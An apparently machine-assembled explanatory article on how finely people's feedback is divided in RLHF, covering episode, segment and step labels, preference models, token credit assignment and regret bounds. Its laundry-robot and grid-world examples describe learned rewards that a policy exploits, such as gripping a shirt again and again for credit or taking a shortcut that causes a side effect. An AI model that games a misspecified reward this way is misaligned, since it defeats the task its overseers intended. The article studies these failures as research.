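# Granularity of human feedback: judging whole episodes, segments or single steps

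## What a person is asked to judge: episodes, segments and steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of what the systems do. It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a tidy room. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, traces its early uses to control problems such as video games, and its fame to the 2022 release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Anyone who uses the method has to choose whether people will judge a whole performance, a few seconds of it, or a single move. Researchers call this choice the granularity of the feedback. It affects how much work the labelling takes and how much a system can learn from each label.

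### The training loop and its vocabulary

The system being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing the next action. The policy acts, and a person labels some of what it did. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those labels. The policy then trains to earn high scores from the reward model and produces new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain that the reward model is needed because a policy may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade in full. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest.

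Suppose a household robot has a basket of ten shirts to fold, and each neatly folded shirt is worth a reward of 1. One pass through the basket is an episode. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $\tau$ is the episode, $H$ is the number of steps in it, $s_h$ is the state at step $h$ (the position of the arm and shirt), and $a_h$ is the action the robot takes there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With no discount, nine good shirts give a return of 9. A partial return is the same sum over part of the episode.

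The *value* of a state is the expected return from that point on. If six shirts remain and the robot usually gets nine in ten right, the value is 5.4. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from the same point. If grabbing the next shirt by the collar cuts the expected return to 5.0, that grab has an advantage of −0.4. *Credit assignment* means working out which actions caused a good or bad result.

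The value of a position and the advantage of a move are easy to confuse, but chess annotators mark them separately. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, point out that published games use one set of symbols for moves, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and another for positions. An excellent move may be the only escape from immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate and still leave a good one. A labeller asked whether a step was good therefore needs to know whether to judge the step itself or the situation it leads to.

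### Three levels on one spectrum

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) define the levels formally in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They treat feedback as a mapping from a target, meaning some set of behaviour, to a feedback value. The levels differ only in how much behaviour the target includes. The table illustrates each definition with the laundry robot and with a ten-line maths solution in which a dropped minus sign in line 4 makes the answer in line 10 wrong.

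| Level | Formal target | Laundry robot | Ten-line solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | $(s_k,a_k)$ | Closing the gripper on that collar was a mistake | Line 4 is wrong |
| Segment | $[(s_k,a_k),\dots,(s_{k+M},a_{k+M})]$ | The third shirt came out badly | Lines 4 to 6, which solve for $x$, are poor |
| Episode | $[(s_0,a_0),\dots,(s_T,a_T)]$ | Today's basket went better than last week's | The final answer is wrong |

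The definitions overlap. A segment with $M=0$ is a single step, and a segment that runs from 0 to $T$ is an episode. Metz and colleagues accordingly call granularity "a spectrum". They also list a level above the episode, feedback on the policy's entire behaviour, such as telling the robot that shirts belong on hangers and need no folding. Such a remark is a general rule and doesn't refer to any particular stretch of behaviour.

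What counts as a step depends on the setting. For the robot, it might be a fraction of a second of arm movement. For the maths solution, it is a line, although the language model writes each line as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). For systems that browse the web or write software over many exchanges, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) adds a level between episode and segment called the turn, which is one complete response from the model.

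Comparisons between surveys need to account for how each one classifies feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies a type of feedback as "episode" only if it requires complete episodes. It classifies feedback that would also work on clips as "segment", even where the original experiment used whole episodes.

The maths example shows that a finer label is not automatically a clearer one. Lines 5 to 9 follow correctly from line 4, which is wrong because it is missing a minus sign. Line 5 is therefore correct as a deduction from the line above it, but it does not lead to the right answer, so it is unclear whether a labeller should mark it correct. The chess annotators had the same problem, and the instructions for labellers have to address it.

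### The unit labelled, the unit scored and the unit updated

"Step-level feedback" can mean that a person labels steps, that the reward model scores steps, or that the training algorithm adjusts the policy step by step. These are separate design choices, and a system can use a different unit for each.

TAMER, a method from 2009, works with single actions throughout. A person scores an agent's actions as it works, a model learns to predict those scores, and the agent uses the predictions to choose each action. Christiano and colleagues instead collected feedback on segments and used it to train a model that scores steps. People watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model was trained on these choices, but it scored a single observation and action (in the Atari games, the last four observations). The policy update then raised or lowered the probability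 of single actions. Since people compared only whole clips, the reward for each step had to be inferred from those comparisons.

With language models, people usually judge whole answers, while the training update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine complete answers to the same prompt. The reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number.

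| System | A person labels | The reward model scores | The policy update changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | One action | One action | The choice of one action |
| Christiano and colleagues | A pair of short clips | One observation and action | The probability of one action |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of whole answers | One whole answer | The probability of each token |

The simplest form of such an update is a formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

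$$\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score of the answer, $b(x)$ a baseline, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ the probability the policy gives to token $y_t$ after the tokens before it. One number in front multiplies the whole sum. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is of this kind. In Zhang's account of it, the baseline is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, and every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If three of eight solutions are right, each token of a right one gets 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.375. The three sound lines that open the faulty maths solution then take exactly the same penalty as the line with the missing minus sign.

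InstructGPT used a different algorithm, PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy and so can give different tokens different credit. This per-token credit is an estimate, because the labellers only ranked whole answers. Zhang notes that researchers still debate how good such estimates are.

Lambert notes that most RLHF systems for language models treat the complete answer as a single action, with no discounting, so one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode. The answer is therefore both an episode and a step, though the labeller judges it as a whole.

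### From a comparison to a score

A verdict on clips can train a model that scores steps because of an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one item to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\sigma^2)-R(\sigma^1)\big)},\qquad R(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

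The left side is the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for one step. If both segments have the same total score, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if $\sigma^1$'s total is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make people's actual choices as likely as possible under the formula.

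The same formula applies at every level. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that comparing two actions is formally the same as comparing two trajectories one step long. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues dropped the sum from the formula and gave each whole answer a single score. They split each ranking of answers into pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

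People's answers are noisier than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the model, disagreement comes from small differences in score, but people also make mistakes when the difference is large, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a tenth of answers were random. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

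Two features of the formula matter for granularity. First, it uses only a clip's total reward, so a three-step clip with step scores of 3, 0 and 0 is indistinguishable from one with scores of 1, 1 and 1. Second, it is based on the assumption that people judge a clip by the reward within it. If someone prefers a clip because it ends with the robot in a promising position, they are judging by value (expected future reward), and the formula will count that future reward as if the robot had earned it during the clip.

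### Context against credit

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off between coarse and fine feedback. Coarse feedback gives the person more context and covers more behaviour per label, but it doesn't identify which part of the behaviour was responsible for the judgement. Fine feedback is much easier to learn from, but is "often impractical or tedious for humans to provide". For example, the owner of a laundry robot can see at a glance whether a basket of laundry came out well, but would need an evening to grade every movement of the robot's arm.

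Wirth and colleagues had earlier arrived at a similar ordering, but their concern was difficulty, whereas the later survey's was tedium. They call comparisons of whole trajectories "arguably the least demanding" for the expert, who can look at how things turned out. Comparing two actions is demanding because the expert has to foresee where each one leads. More labellers can share out tedious work, but they do not help if none of them can tell which action is better. One remedy for difficulty, which Fürnkranz and colleagues used, is to run a given policy onwards from each action, so that the expert can compare outcomes.

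Both versions of the trade-off are rules of thumb that should be tested before anyone relies on them. The amount a person sees can differ from the amount a label covers. Someone who marks line 4 of the maths solution, for example, has normally read lines 1 to 3. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a compromise by Guan and colleagues (2021), who asked about single steps but grouped the questions by episode so that the labeller could follow what was happening. People can therefore give fine-grained labels without losing context, though doing so may still take more time.

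More context doesn't always help, either. Today's basket may have gone better than last week's because it held only T-shirts. Wirth and colleagues considered this a serious obstacle, because a preference between two trajectories that start from different states may reflect the starting states or the policy. They knew of no algorithm that could handle this. In experiments published the same year, Christiano and colleagues used clips that generally started from different states, and their method still worked, so the problem seems less serious in practice than in theory, at least for short clips.

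The claim that fine labels are easier to learn from also holds only if the labels are correct and the learner treats them as the labeller meant them. A tick on line 5 that means "valid deduction" does harm if the system treats it as "on course for the right answer".

### From single actions to reasoning steps

Early work on human feedback used both fine and coarse judgments, so the field did not move steadily from coarse to fine. TAMER (2009) took scores for single actions and treated them as the expected return if the agent acted optimally afterwards. COACH (2017) treated the same kind of score as an advantage, on the grounds that people judge an action against what the learner currently does. At the coarse end, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour et al., 2011) had a robot demonstrate a candidate policy and asked an expert to rank it against others. The method used those rankings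 to estimate a return for whole policies, then used the estimate to build the next candidate.

Short clips became the standard for control tasks after Christiano and colleagues used them in 2017 to train neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. They credit Wilson and colleagues (2012) with a very similar way of asking for judgments, though that work used simulated answers instead of human ones.

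From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, and the unit being judged grew again, to the whole answer. These answers were fairly short, around 500 tokens by Zhang's estimate. Researchers later began labelling single reasoning steps, known as process supervision, for maths problems, where one bad line can invalidate a solution.

Episodes have become far longer. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When it was trained on such problems, its only feedback on each solution was an automatic check of whether it was right or wrong. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, an episode lasted about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, about 260 times the length of a typical answer in the InstructGPT period. Zhang counted 56 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main contribution was a new way to divide credit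 within a language model's episode.

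## How one label is divided among many steps

A person who compares two clips gives one verdict, which training has to turn into changes to the scores of dozens of steps. Language-model training divides a judgment a second time, when it uses one score for a finished answer to adjust the probabilities of hundreds or thousands of tokens. The rules for both divisions are crude, but they work because the same steps also appear in other examples alongside different steps. They fail when steps always appear together.

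### Equal pushes on every step

In the Bradley-Terry model with summed scores, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model currently gives to the choice the person made. Training tries to raise $\log p$. The push on the score of any one step is then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \hat r(s,a)}=(1-p)\,\big[n_1(s,a)-n_2(s,a)\big]$$

where $n_1$ is the number of times the step occurs in the preferred clip and $n_2$ the number of times it occurs in the rejected one. At $p=0.7$, every step that occurs once, and only in the preferred clip, gets a push of 0.3 upwards. Its counterpart in the rejected clip gets 0.3 downwards. A more surprising verdict, at $p=0.2$, produces pushes of 0.8. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the step was any good.

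Suppose the laundry robot's preferred clip runs reach, fumble, grip, lift, and the rejected one runs reach, grip, drop, wait. Reaching and gripping occur once in each clip, so the increases and decreases in their scores cancel. The score for lifting rises by 0.3, but so does the score for fumbling, which contributed nothing. Only further comparisons can correct this. If fumbling appears about as often in rejected clips as in preferred ones, the changes to its score roughly balance out, while the score for lifting keeps rising because lifting appears mostly in preferred clips.

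A neural network doesn't store a separate score for each step, so an update to one step's score also changes the scores of steps that look similar. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analysed reward models that score whole answers and found the same factor, $1-p$, multiplying the difference between the two answers' gradients. Whatever the answers have in common nearly cancels, so two solutions that differ in a single line isolate that line for credit assignment, but the remaining update is small. Among pairs that the model had got equally wrong, updates were larger where the model's internal representations of the two answers lay further apart. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs produced the smallest updates on average. Dividing each pair's update by the distance between its representations improved results on reasoning pairs by over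 5%. With the standard loss, the pairs that best isolate an error may therefore change the reward model least.

### Steps that always occur together

The limits of coarse labels are easiest to see when the label is a number. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that observes which steps occurred in an episode and a noisy total of their rewards. Each episode $k$ then supplies one linear equation:

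$$\sum_{s,a} n_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\approx V_k$$

Here $n_k(s,a)$ counts the visits to each step and $V_k$ is the total. One equation cannot determine many unknown rewards, but episodes with different visit counts give different equations, so the learner can estimate the rewards by least squares.

Now suppose that every episode contains exactly one grip and one lift, and that the total is always 1. A thousand episodes give the same equation a thousand times:

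$$r_{\text{grip}}+r_{\text{lift}}=1$$

Rewards of 0 for gripping and 1 for lifting fit the episode totals perfectly, but so do rewards of 2 and −1. Comparing whole episodes narrows down the rewards even less, because all the totals are equal and any pair of rewards predicts a 50% split.

The two solutions would train the robot to behave very differently. With (0, 1), the robot grips the shirt and lifts it. With (2, −1), gripping has a reward of 2 and lifting has a reward of −1, so the best policy is to grip the shirt, let go and grip it again. The reward model fits its training data without error, but that data contained no such episode. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) proposes a learned way of redistributing a clip's label among its steps, motivated by the concern that wrongly divided credit produces rewards that do not generalise beyond the labelled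 comparisons.

More varied behaviour can separate the rewards for the two actions. If the robot sometimes loses its hold and grips twice before lifting, the total for that episode is 3 under the wrong rewards and 1 under the right ones. Splitting the episode between the grip and the lift also works, even if the robot never fumbles. A label on the grip alone gives $r_{\text{grip}}=0$, and the original equation then gives $r_{\text{lift}}=1$. If the labels are comparisons, a person can judge a clip of gripping against a clip of lifting. The predicted probability that they prefer gripping is 95% if the rewards for gripping and lifting are (2, −1), and 27% if they are (0, 1). Cutting only between one shirt and the next leaves the ambiguity, because each clip still contains a grip and a lift.

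Without variation or a well-placed cut, something other than the labels determines the solution. Efroni and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards, which in this example would give a split near (0.5, 0.5). Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot's paths. They note that comparisons do not uniquely identify the reward for each step, and they add two penalties, one on large scores and one on abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. Such penalties rule out extremes like (2, −1). But an even split is a default with no support from the labels, and it would still give the robot a reward of 0.5 for every repeated grip.

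Misplaced credit isn't always harmful. On robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results with a reward model trained on 1,400 simulated labels than with the true reward. They suggested this might be because the reward model gave positive scores to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. For example, some credit for gripping an object can guide a robot that has not yet managed to lift it. That credit becomes a problem when the robot can collect it repeatedly without finishing the task.

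### The constant that comparisons leave open

A second ambiguity remains even when every step appears in many different mixtures. Adding a constant $c$ to the score of every step raises the totals of two $k$-step clips by $ck$ each, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the constant stays undetermined even when each clip is a single step.

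Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every return changes by the same amount. If episodes can end early, it can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a target, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to each step's reward, every step gives +1, and the best policy avoids the target for as long as possible. Both reward functions fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well.

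Smaller shifts can also cause harm. *Parenting* (2019) considers a reward model that gives +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for an irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent can avoid the side effect by taking a detour of ten extra steps. If every step's reward is 0.2 lower, the detour reduces the total reward by 2 and the side effect reduces it by only 1, so the agent takes the direct route and causes the side effect.

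Christiano and colleagues shifted their reward scores to a mean of zero, which sets the undetermined constant by convention and could easily set it to the wrong value. They also made all episodes a fixed length, so a simulated robot that fell over received a penalty instead of ending its episode. They said they did this because an early ending leaks information about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant partly explains why fixed-length episodes became common.

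*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another repair, which treats a finished episode as continuing forever in its final state with a reward of zero. Some clips then include steps whose reward is known, so the constant can no longer shift the reward of every step. In grid worlds with episodes of varying length, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards performed "catastrophically poorly" without this repair, whether the preferences were synthetic or came from real people.

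Comparisons leave the reward of each step ambiguous because the clips are equally long. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisy comparisons between clips of different lengths determine the reward of every possible step. The proof compares a single step with an empty clip, which has a score of zero. It's hard to imagine asking a labeller to make that comparison, although asking for an absolute rating of a step comes close.

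The problem mostly doesn't affect chat models. When a complete answer is treated as a one-step episode, adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank, and the baseline in the policy update subtracts the 5.

### One score at the end of an answer

When a reward model scores whole answers, the policy update has to divide the score among tokens. The usual set-up gives every token a reward of zero except the last, which receives the answer's score $R$. Without discounting, the return from every position is therefore the same $R$, so any difference in credit between tokens has to come from the baseline.

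In PPO the baseline is the value function, $V(s_t)$. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, this is the chance, given the text so far, that the answer will turn out right. The standard estimate of the advantage adds up changes in value:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The value after the final token counts as zero. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far past the current token the estimate extends. The sum equals $R-V(s_t)$ at $\lambda=1$ and includes only the change across the current token at $\lambda=0$.

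GRPO has no value function. Its group average, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), estimates only the value of the prompt, before any text exists, so the advantage cannot vary with position. (GRPO as first published also divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales all the tokens of an answer alike.)

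The ten-line maths solution with the missing minus sign shows the difference. In the table, each line counts as one action and the values are made up. Three in eight attempts at the problem succeed. The chance of success rises to 50% over the first three lines, which are correct, and falls to 5% after the mistake in line 4.

| Line | Chance of success before it | GRPO | Value function, $\lambda=1$ | Value function, $\lambda=0$ |
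|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | +0.025 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.375 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.375 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 4 (sign dropped) | 0.50 | −0.375 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 5 to 9, each | 0.05 | −0.375 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.375 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At $\lambda=0$, line 4 gets nearly all of the penalty. At $\lambda=1$, line 4 still gets the largest penalty, but the correct lines before it get penalties almost as large.

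GRPO can still learn which lines are good by the same averaging that separates steps in a reward model. If all eight solutions open with the same line, that line gets an advantage of 0.625 from each of the three right answers and −0.375 from each of the five wrong ones, which add up to zero. A faulty second line that appears in two wrong answers and no right ones gets a total of −0.75. The credit is roughly right over many answers, even though it is wrong within each one. This averaging only works when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues note that if every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing.

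Long agent runs provide far fewer comparable steps for this averaging, because two runs soon diverge and seldom reach the same situation again. Zhang describes a run in which a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. *DRACO* (2026) identifies the same defect in GRPO and replaces the single multiplier for a run with a separate one for each step.

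### Value functions in practice

A value function as accurate as the one in the table would be a strong reason to use PPO. In practice, the value function has to be learned from the same single score, since every prefix of an answer gets the same training target, $R$. It can learn to tell prefixes apart only from other answers, in which similar prefixes lead to different results.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to two faults in the value function. The first is that developers commonly start it as a copy of the reward model, which has only learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. Early tokens then get inflated advantages, and in their experiments the policy's answers became much shorter. The second is the common setting $\lambda=0.95$. When the value function's training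 target uses this setting, the final score has a weight of only $0.95^n$ in the target for a token $n$ places earlier. That is about 0.6% at 100 tokens and almost nothing at 1,000, so for most of a long answer the target consists almost entirely of the value function's own earlier guesses.

Yuan and colleagues trained the value function separately before starting PPO, and set $\lambda=1$ for the value function's targets while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. PPO's score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), a later training recipe, adopted both changes.

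These repairs did not settle whether value functions can identify the decisive step. *VinePPO* (2024) had already found that PPO's value network barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps in a solution. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test of whether the network's estimate moves in the same direction as the chance of success. They restarted answers from various points, let the policy finish each one many times, and counted the successes. In one answer, the chance of success fell by 0.992 after a false claim that an equation had only one solution, while the network's estimate rose by 0.036. Over the whole test, the network got the direction right about as often as guessing would, 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end.

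Their remedy has the network predict the change in value at each token and add up the changes, instead of predicting each value separately. It beat ordinary PPO on maths benchmarks by 7.0 and 8.4 points with two sizes of model. Yet in a controlled comparison, the share of correct directions rose only from 50.70% to 52.71%. Either small improvements in credit assignment have a large effect over a whole training run, or part of the gain has another cause.

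### Noise grows with length

Even when the credit is right on average, long answers make it noisy. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, give a short derivation. The update from one answer is a sum of contributions from its tokens. If each contribution has variance $V$ and they are uncorrelated, an answer of $L$ tokens has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)\approx V\cdot L$$

The assumption that an answer's tokens are uncorrelated is questionable, because they share one multiplier. But when He et al. checked the result by generating 128 answers to one maths question with a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared deviation from the average update rose in proportion to answer length.

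By this formula, a 23,000-token solution has 46 times the variance of a 500-token one. Averaging over more answers divides the variance by their number, so the longer task needs about 46 times as many answers for an equally steady update. The push on the one faulty line is no larger than in the short solution.

Trainers can reduce the noise by giving long answers less weight. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, but this also shrinks the updates as answers get longer during training. He et al. proposed weights that avoid this. On a number puzzle called Countdown, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached the same accuracy in 375 steps with these weights as in 1,000 steps without them. Such weighting makes training steadier, but every token in an answer still gets the same credit.

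### What a finer label can repair

Labels on single steps address both difficulties. Grip and lift each get their own equation, however often they occur together, and an error in judging one line of a solution affects only that line instead of all ten.

Step labels don't help when the system uses them incorrectly. Suppose a labeller watches the robot one step at a time and gives a thumbs up to every sensible decision, including gripping the shirt and lifting it. If the system treats each thumbs up as a reward of 1, gripping earns as much reward as lifting. A robot that drops the shirt and grips it again earns extra, unless somebody has also marked the drop as a mistake. This can happen even though the labels are accurate and given separately for each action.

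Clips have the same problem. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge a clip by the quality of its decisions, whereas the summed-score formula assumes that they add up the clip's rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows two trajectories that these rules rank in opposite orders.

One response is to change how the system uses the scores. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when a system learns advantages from comparisons and then treats them as rewards. The undetermined constant then matters again, because it can determine whether the system favors ending an episode. A policy that picks the action with the highest learned advantage avoids this problem, because adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference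 Models for RLHF* instead tries to get people to judge by the rule that the reward model already assumes.

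## How many labels each level needs in theory

Coarser labels leave more for the learner to work out, so it should need more of them. Theorists have estimated how many labels it needs, and their estimates differ enormously depending on whether each label is a thumbs up or a numerical score.

Their usual measure is *learning regret*, the total return a learner loses while it learns. If the best policy has an expected return of $V^*$ and the policy in episode $k$ has $V^{\pi_k}$, the regret after $K$ episodes is

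$$\mathcal R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

If the best policy folds nine shirts per basket and the robot's first policy folds seven, the first episode adds 2 to the regret. In most of the results below, regret over $K$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average regret per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) examines how regret depends on the number of labels per episode. Each episode of $H$ steps is cut into $m$ equal segments, and the learner gets one label at the end of each segment. With $m=1$ the label covers the whole episode, and with $m=H$ every step gets its own label. The learner sees all its states and actions but not the reward for each step, which lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

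### Thumbs up or thumbs down

Under binary feedback, a segment with total reward $x$ gets a thumbs up with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. Du and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret carries the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

They also prove that, once $K$ is large enough, there are problems on which every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

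$$\exp\!\left(\Big(\tfrac12-c_0\Big)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,m\,K}$$

$|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $c_0$ can be any constant between 0 and ½. When $c_0$ is small, the two exponentials nearly match, so a better algorithm cannot remove the factor.

The table gives the factor for $H=100$ and $r_{\max}=0.5$. The last two columns compare the best possible segment with one that earns 10% less.

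| Segments $m$ | Steps in each | Factor | Thumbs up for the best segment | Thumbs up for the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $e^{25}\approx 7\times10^{10}$ | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 20 | $e^{5}\approx 148$ | 99.995% | 99.988% |
| 20 | 5 | $e^{1.25}\approx 3.5$ | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 1 | $e^{0.25}\approx 1.3$ | 62.2% | 61.1% |

The logistic curve is flat at both ends. Whole episodes with totals of 50 and 45 are both on the flat part, and the worse one would get a thumbs down about once in $3\times10^{19}$ viewings. The labels are therefore almost always the same, and the learner can't use them to tell which episode is better. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which fall on the steep part of the curve, where a better segment gets a thumbs up noticeably more often.

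Whole-episode labels do badly in this model because it measures approval from a fixed zero. Someone who grades laundry all week would probably start judging each basket against a normal one, which would move the verdicts back towards the steep part of the curve. Comparisons have a similar effect because they depend only on the difference between the totals, but comparing a superb episode with a terrible one still lands on the flat part.

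Du and colleagues simulated binary feedback on a problem with nine states and five actions, using the same $H$ and $r_{\max}$. They tried nine values of $m$ from 1 to 100, with 20 runs of 30,000 episodes for each. Regret fell rapidly as $m$ rose, which supports the direction of the theorem, but the simulations cannot confirm the size of its bound at $m=1$. Returns in this problem lie between −50 and 50, so regret cannot exceed 3 million in 30,000 episodes. The lower bound at $m=1$ takes effect only after more than $10^{21}$ episodes, and in practice a learner with $m=1$ fails to learn.

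### Numerical totals

Under sum feedback, the label is a noisy total of the segment's rewards. Du and colleagues' algorithm has regret of about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\sqrt{HK}$, and they prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|HK}$. The main term of the algorithm's regret depends on $m$, the number of segments per episode, only through a logarithm, so twenty labels per episode are hardly better than one.

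This is because regret depends only on the returns of whole episodes. Splitting an episode produces more observations, but each covers a smaller part of the return. In the model, every step adds noise with a variance of up to 1, so a single label for 100 steps can have a noise variance of 100. Twenty labels that cover five steps each can have a variance of 5 each, and their sum again has a variance of 100. In simulations with three states, five actions and 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost constant for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

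This result is consistent with the grip-and-lift example, where whole-episode totals could not separate two actions that always occurred together. The learner here can avoid that problem by experimenting. If it estimates that each grip earns 2, it will try gripping twice, find that the total is still 1, and correct its estimate. Du and colleagues also assume that some mixture of policies can separate every step's reward. Their bound includes a start-up term that does not grow with $K$ but is larger when the separation is poor.

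The assumption about noise matters more for human labellers, whose ratings could behave in two ways that the theorem doesn't cover. If a person's rating is equally imprecise whether it covers five steps or a hundred, adding up twenty ratings gives twenty times the noise variance of one rating for the whole episode, so splitting the episode makes the estimate of its return worse. If people instead lose track of long episodes, splitting helps.

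Two papers from 2021 had already studied $m=1$. Efroni and colleagues studied sum feedback, and Du and colleagues improve on their regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$ by starting with a planned round of exploration. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, by Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, studied a binary label for each episode. Its learner maximises the chance of a thumbs up, whereas Du and colleagues' learner maximises the total reward, so the two regret bounds are not comparable. The two goals can also lead to different behaviour. If a robot maximising approval has folded nine shirts neatly, it is almost sure of a thumbs up and has little reason to take care over the tenth. Its best action therefore depends on what it did earlier, which makes planning harder.

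### Regret per judgment

Regret is measured over episodes, but labelling effort depends on the number of judgments. With $m$ labels per episode, $K$ episodes require $mK$ judgments. Under sum feedback, labelling every step of a 100-step episode takes 100 times as many judgments as labelling the whole episode, for roughly the same regret.

Binary feedback involves a real trade-off. If $c_0$ is negligible, the lower bound implies an average loss per episode proportional to $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\sqrt{m/K}$. Fixing the loss at some target and solving for $K$ gives

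$$K\propto m\,e^{Hr_{\max}/m},\qquad \text{judgments}=mK\propto m^{2}e^{Hr_{\max}/m}$$

The figures below use the same $H$ and $r_{\max}$ as before. Only their ratios mean anything.

| Segments $m$ | Steps in each | Relative number of episodes | Relative number of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $5\times10^{21}$ | $5\times10^{21}$ |
| 5 | 20 | 110,000 | 551,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,480 | 14,800 |
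| 25 | 4 | 185 | 4,620 |
| 50 | 2 | 136 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 1 | 165 | 16,500 |

By this count, segments of four steps need the fewest judgments, and labelling every step takes 3.6 times as many. Single steps need more because a thumbs up is about as noisy for one step as for four, while the difference to be detected is a quarter of the size. In general, the number of judgments is lowest at $m=Hr_{\max}/2$, where the largest possible total for a segment is 2 and the chance of a thumbs up ranges from 12% to 88%.

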